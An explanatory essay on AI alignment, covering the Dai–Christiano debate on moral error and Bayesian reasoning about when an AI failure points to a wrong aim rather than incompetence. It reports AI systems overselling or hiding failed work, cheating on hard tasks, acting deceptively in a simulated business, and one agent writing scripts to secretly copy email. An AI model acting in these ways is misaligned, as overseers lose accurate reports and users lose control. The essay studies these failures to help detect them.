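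Suppose the company has lost 300 customers and asks its agent to keep the others from cancelling. The agent sends each of them a cheerful message every day because it believes people enjoy the attention, which is a psychological error. It also hides the cancellation button because it has concluded that customers who stay are better off and that their loss of choice doesn't matter, which is a moral error. The managers may be pleased at first and object only after imagining themselves as customers. In that case, the agent correctly judged what they wanted at the time but not what they would value on reflection. If it was trying to do what the company wanted, it was aligned throughout under the intent definition.

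### How a helpful system could corrupt people's values

Wei Dai objected that Christiano's definition classifies problems Dai considers crucial and urgent as "competence" problems, which people may assume matter less. In several of his examples, a system damages the values of the people it is trying to help.

Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning systems, which often give absurd answers to inputs designed to fool them (adversarial examples) and to inputs unlike anything in their training. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People formed their moral judgement in a limited range of circumstances, and an AI system could take them far outside that range without meaning any harm.

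One way a well-meaning AI system could err is by giving people too much power too quickly. A decent mayor who has always had to persuade a council has had no practice deciding what to do when nobody can refuse her. Dai compares this to the saying that power corrupts. If an AI system gave many people such power within a few years, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might no longer give sensible answers.

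New technology could also offer options that some parts of human motivation can't resist, such as the more addictive video games and social media that Dai mentions. A system that infers people's wishes from their choices would miss the harm, as in the case of the man trying to quit smoking.

His other main worry is that when a user asks for help with a moral question, the system might reply with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. This could happen even if the system accepts the argument itself and isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

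Even a search for ways to improve the world could turn up such arguments. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 appeals to people for a bad reason, and appeals to them more than any good proposal does. If a system drafts ten proposals and keeps the most popular, there is about a 1% chance that it keeps a bad one. If it drafts 10,000, it almost certainly will. The system was only searching for what people would like best, but a search that wide is likely to select a proposal they like because of a flaw in their judgement.

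Christiano agreed that this was a real problem, but thought it was further from alignment than other safety problems and deserved its own name. He would describe it as society's values changing in ways people don't endorse, which also happens without AI. Dai accepted that some of these harms would happen without AI, but expected AI to make them much worse by speeding up the invention of new technologies more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

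They also disagreed about the size of the risk. Christiano guessed that clearly superhuman AI had a better than one-in-three chance of arriving within roughly two decades, and that misalignment would then destroy about 20% of the future's value, for an expected loss of about 7%. He thought work on how values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought the risk from well-meaning systems that corrupt values was about as large as the risk from badly motivated ones, and put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that time. These were guesses made in 2018, and Dai said he didn't know how to calculate such things. But he pointed out that about 20 people were working full time on AI motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody was working full time on the corruption of values. Christiano accepted that a ratio of about ten to one would be reasonable.

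The disagreement is partly about what moral error is. Dai thought the phrase "values changing in ways we don't endorse" assumed too much. Mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, so they would not say they merely have preferences about how those beliefs should change. If there are also truths about what is good, or about what a particular person really values, then a system that helps people reach the wrong conclusion has failed them even if they are content with it. If there are only preferences, less is lost, because the values people end up with are still their own. Dai wanted designers to allow for both possibilities, since nobody knows which is correct.

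### The suffering of simulated minds

In a separate discussion, Dai and Christiano considered how a powerful AI system might predict people's behaviour by simulating them in such detail that the simulated people were conscious and could suffer. Researchers call the mistreatment of such minds "mindcrime". Dai imagined a system whose designer had written an algorithm for inferring what the user wants. The algorithm generally works well, but it never infers that the user objects to mindcrime, so the system commits it.

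Dai first thought that this system was trying to do something the user didn't want. Christiano said that it was trying to do what the user wants but had made a moral error, so it was still aligned. He agreed that "trying to do what the user wants" was ambiguous and said he meant it de dicto, so that a system qualifies if it aims to do whatever the user wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. Asking the user would have prevented the harm, but a system asks only if it suspects that the answer matters, which this one did not.

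Whether Christiano's verdict is right depends on why the system failed to infer the objection. It may have had too little evidence because the user had never mentioned simulated minds. If it stops as soon as the user tells it to, it was evidently aiming at the user's wishes. But a hand-written algorithm may have no way to represent a wish about simulated minds. In that case, nothing the user says will change how the system treats those minds, and calling it aligned raises the same difficulty as Kosoy's "true reward" symbol.

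In a harder case, a user says that simulated minds don't matter, but she would change her mind after a week's thought. A system that acts on her stated view does what she asked. It has still made a mistake by the standard Christiano has in mind, which is her idealised wishes, but nobody can correct it yet because she shares the error.

Dai wanted to measure how serious an error could be before a system stopped being aligned. He suggested calling a system X% aligned if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X% of the most value physically possible. Christiano replied that a system with unlimited computing power would no longer have the imperfect models of people that cause these errors in practice. A system could therefore score 100% and still commit mindcrime on any computer people could build. Christiano suggested calling Dai's property "asymptotically aligned" and keeping "aligned"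 for how a system behaves in the real world.

### Kosoy's simulation example

The well-meaning system in Kosoy's example is mistaken about which world it lives in. She calls the system Alpha and a hostile superintelligence Beta. Beta has no direct contact with Alpha and influences it only because Alpha reasons about what Beta might be doing. Alpha comes to believe that it is probably inside a simulation that Beta is running. In the simulated world, the user would approve of some drastic, irreversible step. Alpha takes the step, but it is actually in the real world, which Beta can then reshape according to inhuman values.

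The arithmetic shows how good intentions can lead to this. Suppose Alpha is 99.9% sure that it is in the simulation, where the step is worth one unit to the user, and believes that in the real world the step would cost the user 500 units. The expected value is

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 500 = 0.499

so acting looks better than doing nothing. Alpha has weighed the user's interests properly. Its error is in the 99.9%.

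Shah argued that it would be hard to call Alpha intent aligned if it could predict that the user would tell it not to take the step. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not be able to predict this, because it thinks it is almost certainly dealing with the user in the simulated world, who would say yes. If Alpha asked anyway, the real user would probably refuse. But Kosoy also thought that someone might have manipulated the real user into agreeing, and that Alpha's false belief about the simulation might defeat any safeguards it had against manipulation.

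This is an unusual competence failure. The company can show its agent a few European dates to find out whether it misreads them. The same kind of test wouldn't work on Alpha's belief if the simulated world looks just like the real one, since every observation would fit both. Alpha may also be far better than its designers at every task they know how to test.

Kosoy's remedy was to build in starting assumptions that guarantee some actions are safe in the short term, such as leaving the world alone and asking the user questions from a restricted range. These assumptions would rule out from the start any hypothesis that led Alpha to act without consulting the user. She conceded that a system with good intentions and the right starting assumptions would also be safe, but said that its safety would come entirely from the assumptions. Shah replied that this was equally true of her own approach.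 Both points seem right. Kosoy and Shah agree that a good aim doesn't protect a system from a bad enough picture of the world, but they differ over how likely such a picture is.

### Help first, and nothing irreversible meanwhile

Shah's main reply to Dai was that a system doesn't need to know the right values at the start. He thought a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and, until they do, avoid irreversible actions with large effects. For example, the agent that hid the cancellation button could have proposed the change to the managers and explained why a customer might resent it.

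He was less optimistic about protecting people's values from manipulation by others. A system has to be very competent to do that, and it can't build up that competence slowly while the manipulation is going on. But he thought this problem was further away and therefore less urgent. Dai asked why it should be further away, and added that people would need to start work even on a distant problem, if only to find out whether it was so hard that they should delay advanced AI.

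Dai agreed that a system could easily realise that it ought to help people understand their values, but thought that helping them would be much harder. He also objected to the second half of Shah's reply, arguing that "irreversible" already presupposes values. Nobody can undo every consequence of an action. When people call an action reversible, they mean they can undo the consequences they care about. If the company restores a deleted account from a backup, the deletion still used electricity and left a line in a log, but it counts as reversed because nobody cares about those effects.

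A system that is only slightly unsure of its user's values can follow Shah's rule by avoiding anything irreversible under any of the likely sets of values. This stops working when the possible values vary very widely. Dai's example is a person who thinks that preventing suffering is all that matters, and who might conclude that she should devote everything she has to stopping humanity from settling space. For her, a year devoted to anything else is an irreversible loss. If a system gave real weight to both her values and more ordinary ones, almost any action, including waiting, would be irreversible under at least one set of values.

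Alex Turner, who was working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, thought Dai's objection went too far. His method penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve various goals, and he reported that it produced the desired behaviour even when those goals were simple or random. In the company's case, the goals might be to have as many accounts as possible, as few as possible, or the most accounts whose names begin with B. Permanently deleting 300 customers makes the agent much less able to achieve the first goal, and probably the third. Moving them to an archive hardly affects any of the three. The penalty is therefore smaller for archiving, even though none of the goals resembles what the company wants.

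Turner had not yet published those results. He also conceded that a user with complicated values could still lose something from the status quo continuing or from some objectively mild event, but he considered such losses mostly negligible. For the person in Dai's example, the continuing status quo is the whole problem. But few operators have values like hers, and a company that wants to protect its customers needs only a rough idea of what can't be undone. Dai's point is much stronger against a system that acts for everybody.

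### Why ordinary tests of competence fail

Suppose a manager asks the agent whether the company owes compensation to the 300 customers, and the agent gives a moving argument that it owes them nothing. If the argument is wrong, the company wants to know whether the agent could have done better, but all the methods for finding out require someone who can recognise a better answer. Rewording the prompt and sampling a hundred replies will produce other answers without showing which is right. Training the agent on good examples requires someone to choose them first.

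We can check the deleted accounts against the billing records, but most disputed moral questions have no such record. Specialists disagree about these questions, often even after hearing each other's best arguments, so asking a panel of experts may show only which view its members already favoured.

The system may also share its graders' mistakes. Suppose people grade two systems on 100 moral questions, and the graders are right about 80 of them. The first system has learned to answer as the graders would, so it scores 100 even though only 80 of its answers are right. The second system answers every question correctly and scores 80. A developer who trusts the test will choose the first system, and training on those grades would push the second towards the graders' errors. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the first system will make the same 20 mistakes and the graders will mark them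 correct again.

Watching how the system responds to correction fails for a similar reason. An operator who has made the same moral error won't correct the system, and may even thank it if its argument persuaded them into the error.

The company can still test the agent indirectly. It can ask a fresh copy of the agent to argue that the company does owe compensation. If the manager finds this argument equally convincing, he has learned that the agent's persuasiveness is not evidence that it is right. The company can also hide a plain error in a long moral argument, such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through, and check whether the agent points it out. An agent that accepts the argument reasons badly, whatever the right conclusion is. Passing is much weaker evidence, because an agent can avoid such errors and still start from a false premise.

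In later forum discussions, Dai called some AI safety problems "illegible". One commenter took this to mean that nobody can tell how much progress they have made or how much work remains. The commenter did not think most of the dangers under discussion were illegible in this sense, but made an exception for moral error and philosophical questions about the welfare of AI systems.

One argument for treating these failures as more dangerous than visible ones is that they are hard to see. A developer who catches a model lying about its work has a clear reason to delay its release, but moral advice that is polished, sincere and mistaken gives the developer no such reason. Fixing the visible faults could even make things worse if it persuades people to rely on the system for decisions they would otherwise have made themselves. This is a good reason to look for moral errors deliberately instead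 of waiting for an incident to reveal them. It does not show that they are the greater danger overall, because a system with a wrong aim may also be hard to catch and, unlike a sincere one, has a reason to avoid being caught.

### Three possible remedies

One response is to widen the definition of alignment to cover moral error. Dai preferred a broad definition and cited the one on Arbital, a website that explained ideas from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital defined alignment as the whole study of how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes. Christiano objected that a better understanding of physics would then count as progress in alignment, because it might stop an AI from accidentally causing a laboratory disaster. Dai suggested limiting the term to problems that AI makes much worse or that the design of AI systems might help solve.

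The limit would exclude most of physics, and a broad term makes it harder for a safety assessment to omit moral errors. But the broad term would be poorly suited to judging failures, because an agent that hid the cancellation button after sincerely misjudging what customers were owed would get the same label as one that hid it to improve its own score. Better moral judgement would help the sincere agent but might only help the other find better excuses. Dai himself said that "beneficial AI" for the broad field and "alignment" for the narrow problem would be the best terms on their merits, if everyone could agree to switch.

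Another response is to keep the narrow definition and separately require wisdom or philosophical competence. This is compatible with Christiano's terms, because he would class making a system competent enough to avoid particular catastrophic mistakes under "AI safety". Dai proposed building AI systems that help with philosophical questions at least as well as with technical ones, for example by training them to imitate human philosophers. A user could then ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt him, or whether an argument that had just convinced him was good.

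Christiano thought two existing lines of research might help here. In factored cognition, a system breaks a hard question into small ones that separate helpers can answer. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. Both give a person a better chance of finding the weak step in an argument. But the judge of a debate still has the human weaknesses that make persuasive false arguments dangerous.

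The separate requirement is the most useful for an investigator, who must then judge both whether the agent was trying to serve the company and whether its moral judgement is good enough for the company to rely on. The answer may be yes to the first and no to the second. However, nobody can yet say which test, or what score on it, would satisfy the requirement.

The remaining response is to have the system defer to people by following instructions, leaving moral questions to them, and never acting on a moral theory of its own. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that following instructions safely leaves more room for error than getting long-term values right. A small flaw in a system's idea of the good could matter enormously if the system reshaped the world to fit it, but the same flaw does much less damage if the system asks people before acting.

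Deference can also fail. A system has to recognise a moral question before it can hand it over, and the system that committed mindcrime never did. Deference depends too on the people the system defers to. Dai warned against assuming that a system's user or supervisor is safe, since someone who has had too much power for too long may give terrible instructions. Christiano had discussed a partial answer with him, in which a person reflects at their own pace, shielded from competition and outside pressure, and takes control of their resources only when they are ready. Dai was not fully satisfied. Christiano thought a bigger obstacle was that most people don't care whether their values drift.

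Deference is also easier to apply to actions than to advice. The company can forbid its agent to change the cancellation page without approval. But when the manager asks what the company owes its customers, the agent has to answer, and the arguments it chooses may determine what he decides. The company could tell the agent to give the best case for each side, say which premises people dispute, and leave out its own conclusion, but the agent would still have to judge what the best case is.

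## How growing capability weakens the excuse of incompetence

Incompetence is a better excuse for failing at a hard task than at an easy one, and as AI systems improve, many hard tasks become easy for them. A diner who finds a wrong total on the bill will think little of it if a trainee added it up in his head, but may wonder whether the error was deliberate if an accountant used a calculator. By the same reasoning, a failure that looked innocent in an older model should look more suspicious in a more capable one.

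### Putting numbers on the suspicion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much more suspicious. Let w be the probability, before anything goes wrong, that the system has a wrong aim. Let f be the chance that a system with that aim fails at the task, and h the chance that an honest system fails at it, where "honest" means having the right aim. After a failure,

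P(wrong aim | failure) = w × f / (w × f + (1 − w) × h)

Suppose the company initially sees a 10% chance that its agent has a wrong aim, and thinks that a wrong aim would make it fail half the time. If an honest agent would also fail half the time, a failure leaves that probability at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%. If an honest agent would fail only 1% of the time, a failure raises it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%.

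| How often an honest system fails | Probability of a wrong aim after one failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 1% | 85% |

The starting figure of 10% is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. Someone who starts at 1% reaches only 34% in the last row.

The honest failure rate must also include every way a well-meaning system can fail, and greater skill prevents only some of these failures. No model can recognise a paying customer if all the records list them as a test account. If misleading records make an honest agent fail in 4% of jobs, its failure rate can't fall below 4%, and one failure can't raise the suspicion above 58%.

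Growing capability weakens the excuse of incompetence much more for the agent's report than for the deletion. Sorting 1,200 accounts may still be difficult for the agent, but if it knows it has deleted 300 customers, it can easily say so. Suppose an honest agent would get the sorting wrong in 20% of jobs and leave out a loss it knew about in 1%, while a dishonest agent would do each in 50%. If we start with a 10% suspicion that the agent is dishonest, the deletion alone raises it to 22%, and the omission from the report alone raises it to 85%.

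### The presumption of ordinary error

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London had to decide how much weight to give the excuse of incompetence in thousands of real cases. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned.

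They searched X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included an image or a link to a shared conversation, and collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded 94.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9, with instructions to "default to mundane error" when it was unclear whether a post showed scheming or a mistake. A post counted only if it scored at least 5, which required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation more plausible than an ordinary one. That left 895 posts describing 698 separate incidents.

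Most of these only just qualified, since 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored as high as 8. In the case that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer of a popular programming library for rejecting its code. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Opus 4.6's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model therefore applied the rule about as well as a person would, but a person looking at a screenshot may also be unable to tell whether an AI had the wrong aim or made a mistake.

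Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that developers released several models and agent tools during those months. More use, more capable models, new reporting habits or a greater propensity to scheme could each explain the rise. To measure propensity, the researchers would need to know how often a model could have schemed and didn't. If people gave agents five times as many jobs, incidents would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved the same.

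Ordinary error also remained a good explanation for much of the worst damage. In one case, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache of temporary files, and it wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. The researchers accept that misunderstood instructions may explain such losses better than scheming. They expect this explanation to become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models improve, and recommend tracking whether a growing share of incidents looks strategic.

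Later counts come close to that measure. The team now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that the share of incidents in the more serious categories had risen, particularly for deception and conflict with users' intentions. But a serious incident may still be a mistake, and the Hugging Face incident in July may have led people to post cases they would otherwise have ignored.

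Even when inability clearly doesn't explain a failure well, there can be explanations other than a wrong aim. Eastern Eye describes a personal agent that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to give its user the place. The agent used the booking system effectively, but it may have thought that its user would approve. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injections (instructions planted in the material an agent reads), but was uncertain.

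### Harder tasks for better systems

The calculation compares systems on the same task, but people rarely keep giving a better system the same work. Suppose an honest old agent would lose customers in 20% of jobs with 1,200 accounts, and an honest new agent in only 1%. The company therefore gives the new agent 50,000 accounts from six merged databases, a job where an honest new agent would fail 20% of the time. If the new agent failed on the old job, the suspicion would rise to 85%, but if it fails on the new job, the suspicion rises only to 22%, as it did for the old agent.

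Harder tasks can also change how often a wrong aim leads to failure. Greenblatt reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that misalignment was more common when he pushed AI systems near their limits. This makes sense for a system that tries to look successful, because it has little reason to fake work it can easily do. On an easy job, such a system might fail 2% of the time and an honest one 1%. On a hard job, the figures might be 80% and 40%. The wrong aim doubles the failure rate in both cases, so either failure would raise a 10% suspicion of a wrong aim to 18%. Failure at an easy task is therefore especially strong evidence of a wrong aim only if that aim would give the system a reason to fail at it.

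Greenblatt's comparison of two Claude models shows how hard it is to separate a change in the model from a change in the tasks it is given. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. He thinks this was mostly because it could work with up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once instead of 200,000, so it could finish more before this problem began. Its tendency to leave tasks incomplete seemed only moderately weaker. But he saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of its attempts on some kinds of task. However, at about the time the model came out, he had begun to give AI systems more of the very hard, hard-to-grade tasks on which cheating is common.

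### Uneven ability

A system can have a high average success rate and still be weak at some tasks. In his June 2026 post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reported that Anthropic's new model Fable 5 had correctly answered every question he had asked it. He still called capabilities "jagged" and expected other models to do better on some tasks.

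Suppose an honest agent fails at 1% of ordinary clean-up jobs, but there is a 10% chance that this job falls into a gap, such as European dates, where it would fail 60% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069

or about 7%, and one failure raises the suspicion to 45% instead of 85%. A small chance of a large gap is enough to make the excuse respectable again.

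The company can improve this estimate by testing the agent on dates like those in the deleted customers' records. If the agent reads them correctly, the company can remove the gap from the calculation, and the suspicion returns to 85%. If the agent misreads them often enough to fail 60% of such jobs, the suspicion falls to 8%, slightly below where it started. Strength in coding or mathematics can't substitute for this test, because it is weak evidence of whether the agent can read a particular date format.

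### Failures that nobody sees

More capable systems may also be better at hiding their failures. Greenblatt's impression is that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check.

Suppose a system with a wrong aim still fails half the time but hides nine out of ten failures, while an honest system fails 1% of the time and hides nothing. The company then sees the first system fail in only 5% of its jobs, so a visible failure raises the suspicion of a wrong aim to 36%, instead of the 85% it would reach if no failures were hidden.

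Apparent success also becomes less reassuring. If neither system hid anything, a job that seemed to go well would lower the suspicion from 10% to about 5%. With the hiding, such a job lowers it only to 9.6%. The company can recover some of the lost evidence by checking a random sample of the jobs that seemed to succeed against the database. It should count the failures it finds along with those the agent reported.

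### Two forecasts

As AI systems improve, they should fail less often from incompetence, but wrong aims should persist or grow subtler. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, supports the prediction about wrong aims, arguing that the risks "scale directly with model capabilities". But it doesn't measure how fast the risks grow or account for developers getting better at measuring what they want.

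In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the overselling and unfinished work he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that these problems would be virtually gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

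His predictions apply to work that is as difficult for future models, relative to their ability, as his own work was for the Opus models, and about as hard to check. A new model's success on last year's tasks is therefore not enough to confirm them. He also thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on the work that is hardest to check, where human experts often disagree, and he expected subtler forms on easier work.

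Even if the behaviour fades, that won't prove incompetence caused it. Developers have commercial reasons to train away faults that customers notice, and that training could remove a wrong aim or only its visible effects. Without such efforts, Greenblatt would expect misalignment to get worse near the limits of a model's ability.

The year Greenblatt allowed runs until April 2027, and the evidence so far is mixed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) discusses a test in which models run a simulated business. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all behaved deceptively in it. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but the newer Fable 5's behaviour moved back towards that of the earlier models. Since they all ran the same kind of business, harder work is a poor explanation for the relapse. Andon Labs thinks models learn bad behaviour that training rewards and then rationalise it, which would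 be one of the subtler forms that Greenblatt expected.

Anthropic found a clearer improvement when it simulated a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took such actions substantially less often, though still at "concerning rates". Neither this test nor the simulated business measures how often models oversell ordinary work, so they can't show whether his predictions are right. But they are evidence against the simplest version of the competence forecast, in which misconduct falls steadily with each new model.

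### What to record about a failure

An incident report should state how difficult the job was for the system, which may be quite different from how difficult it would be for a person. For the clean-up, the report should record the number of accounts, the date formats, how many steps the agent had already taken, and how close it was to the limit of the text it can handle at once.

The report should also give the agent's success rate on matched jobs, meaning those that resemble the failed one in these respects. The company needs many matched jobs before it can use the most incriminating row of the table. After twenty without a failure, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, and at that rate one failure would raise the suspicion only to 28%. The company would need about 300 matched jobs without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1%.

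The company also can't use its agent's own failure rate as an estimate of an honest agent's, because a wrong aim may have caused some of the failures. Its agent deleted customers in 8 of 20 reruns, but in only 1 of 20 when the company reminded it to check the login dates. Without the reminder, an honest agent would probably fail at a rate somewhere between those two. The suspicion of a wrong aim would be 12% if that rate were 40%, and 53% if it were 5%, so the deletion alone doesn't show whether the agent had a wrong aim.

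Finally, the company should record whether failures become less common as its models become more capable. It can run the old jobs again on each new model, along with harder ones that are as difficult for the new model as the old jobs were for its predecessor. If the new model fails only on the harder jobs, incompetence is a good explanation, although a habit of faking difficult work would produce the same pattern. The company can test for that habit by giving the model the same job and varying how easy the result is to check. Lack of skill should cause about as many failures whether or not a check seems likely, so a model that fails mainly when a check seems unlikely probably has the skill to do better.
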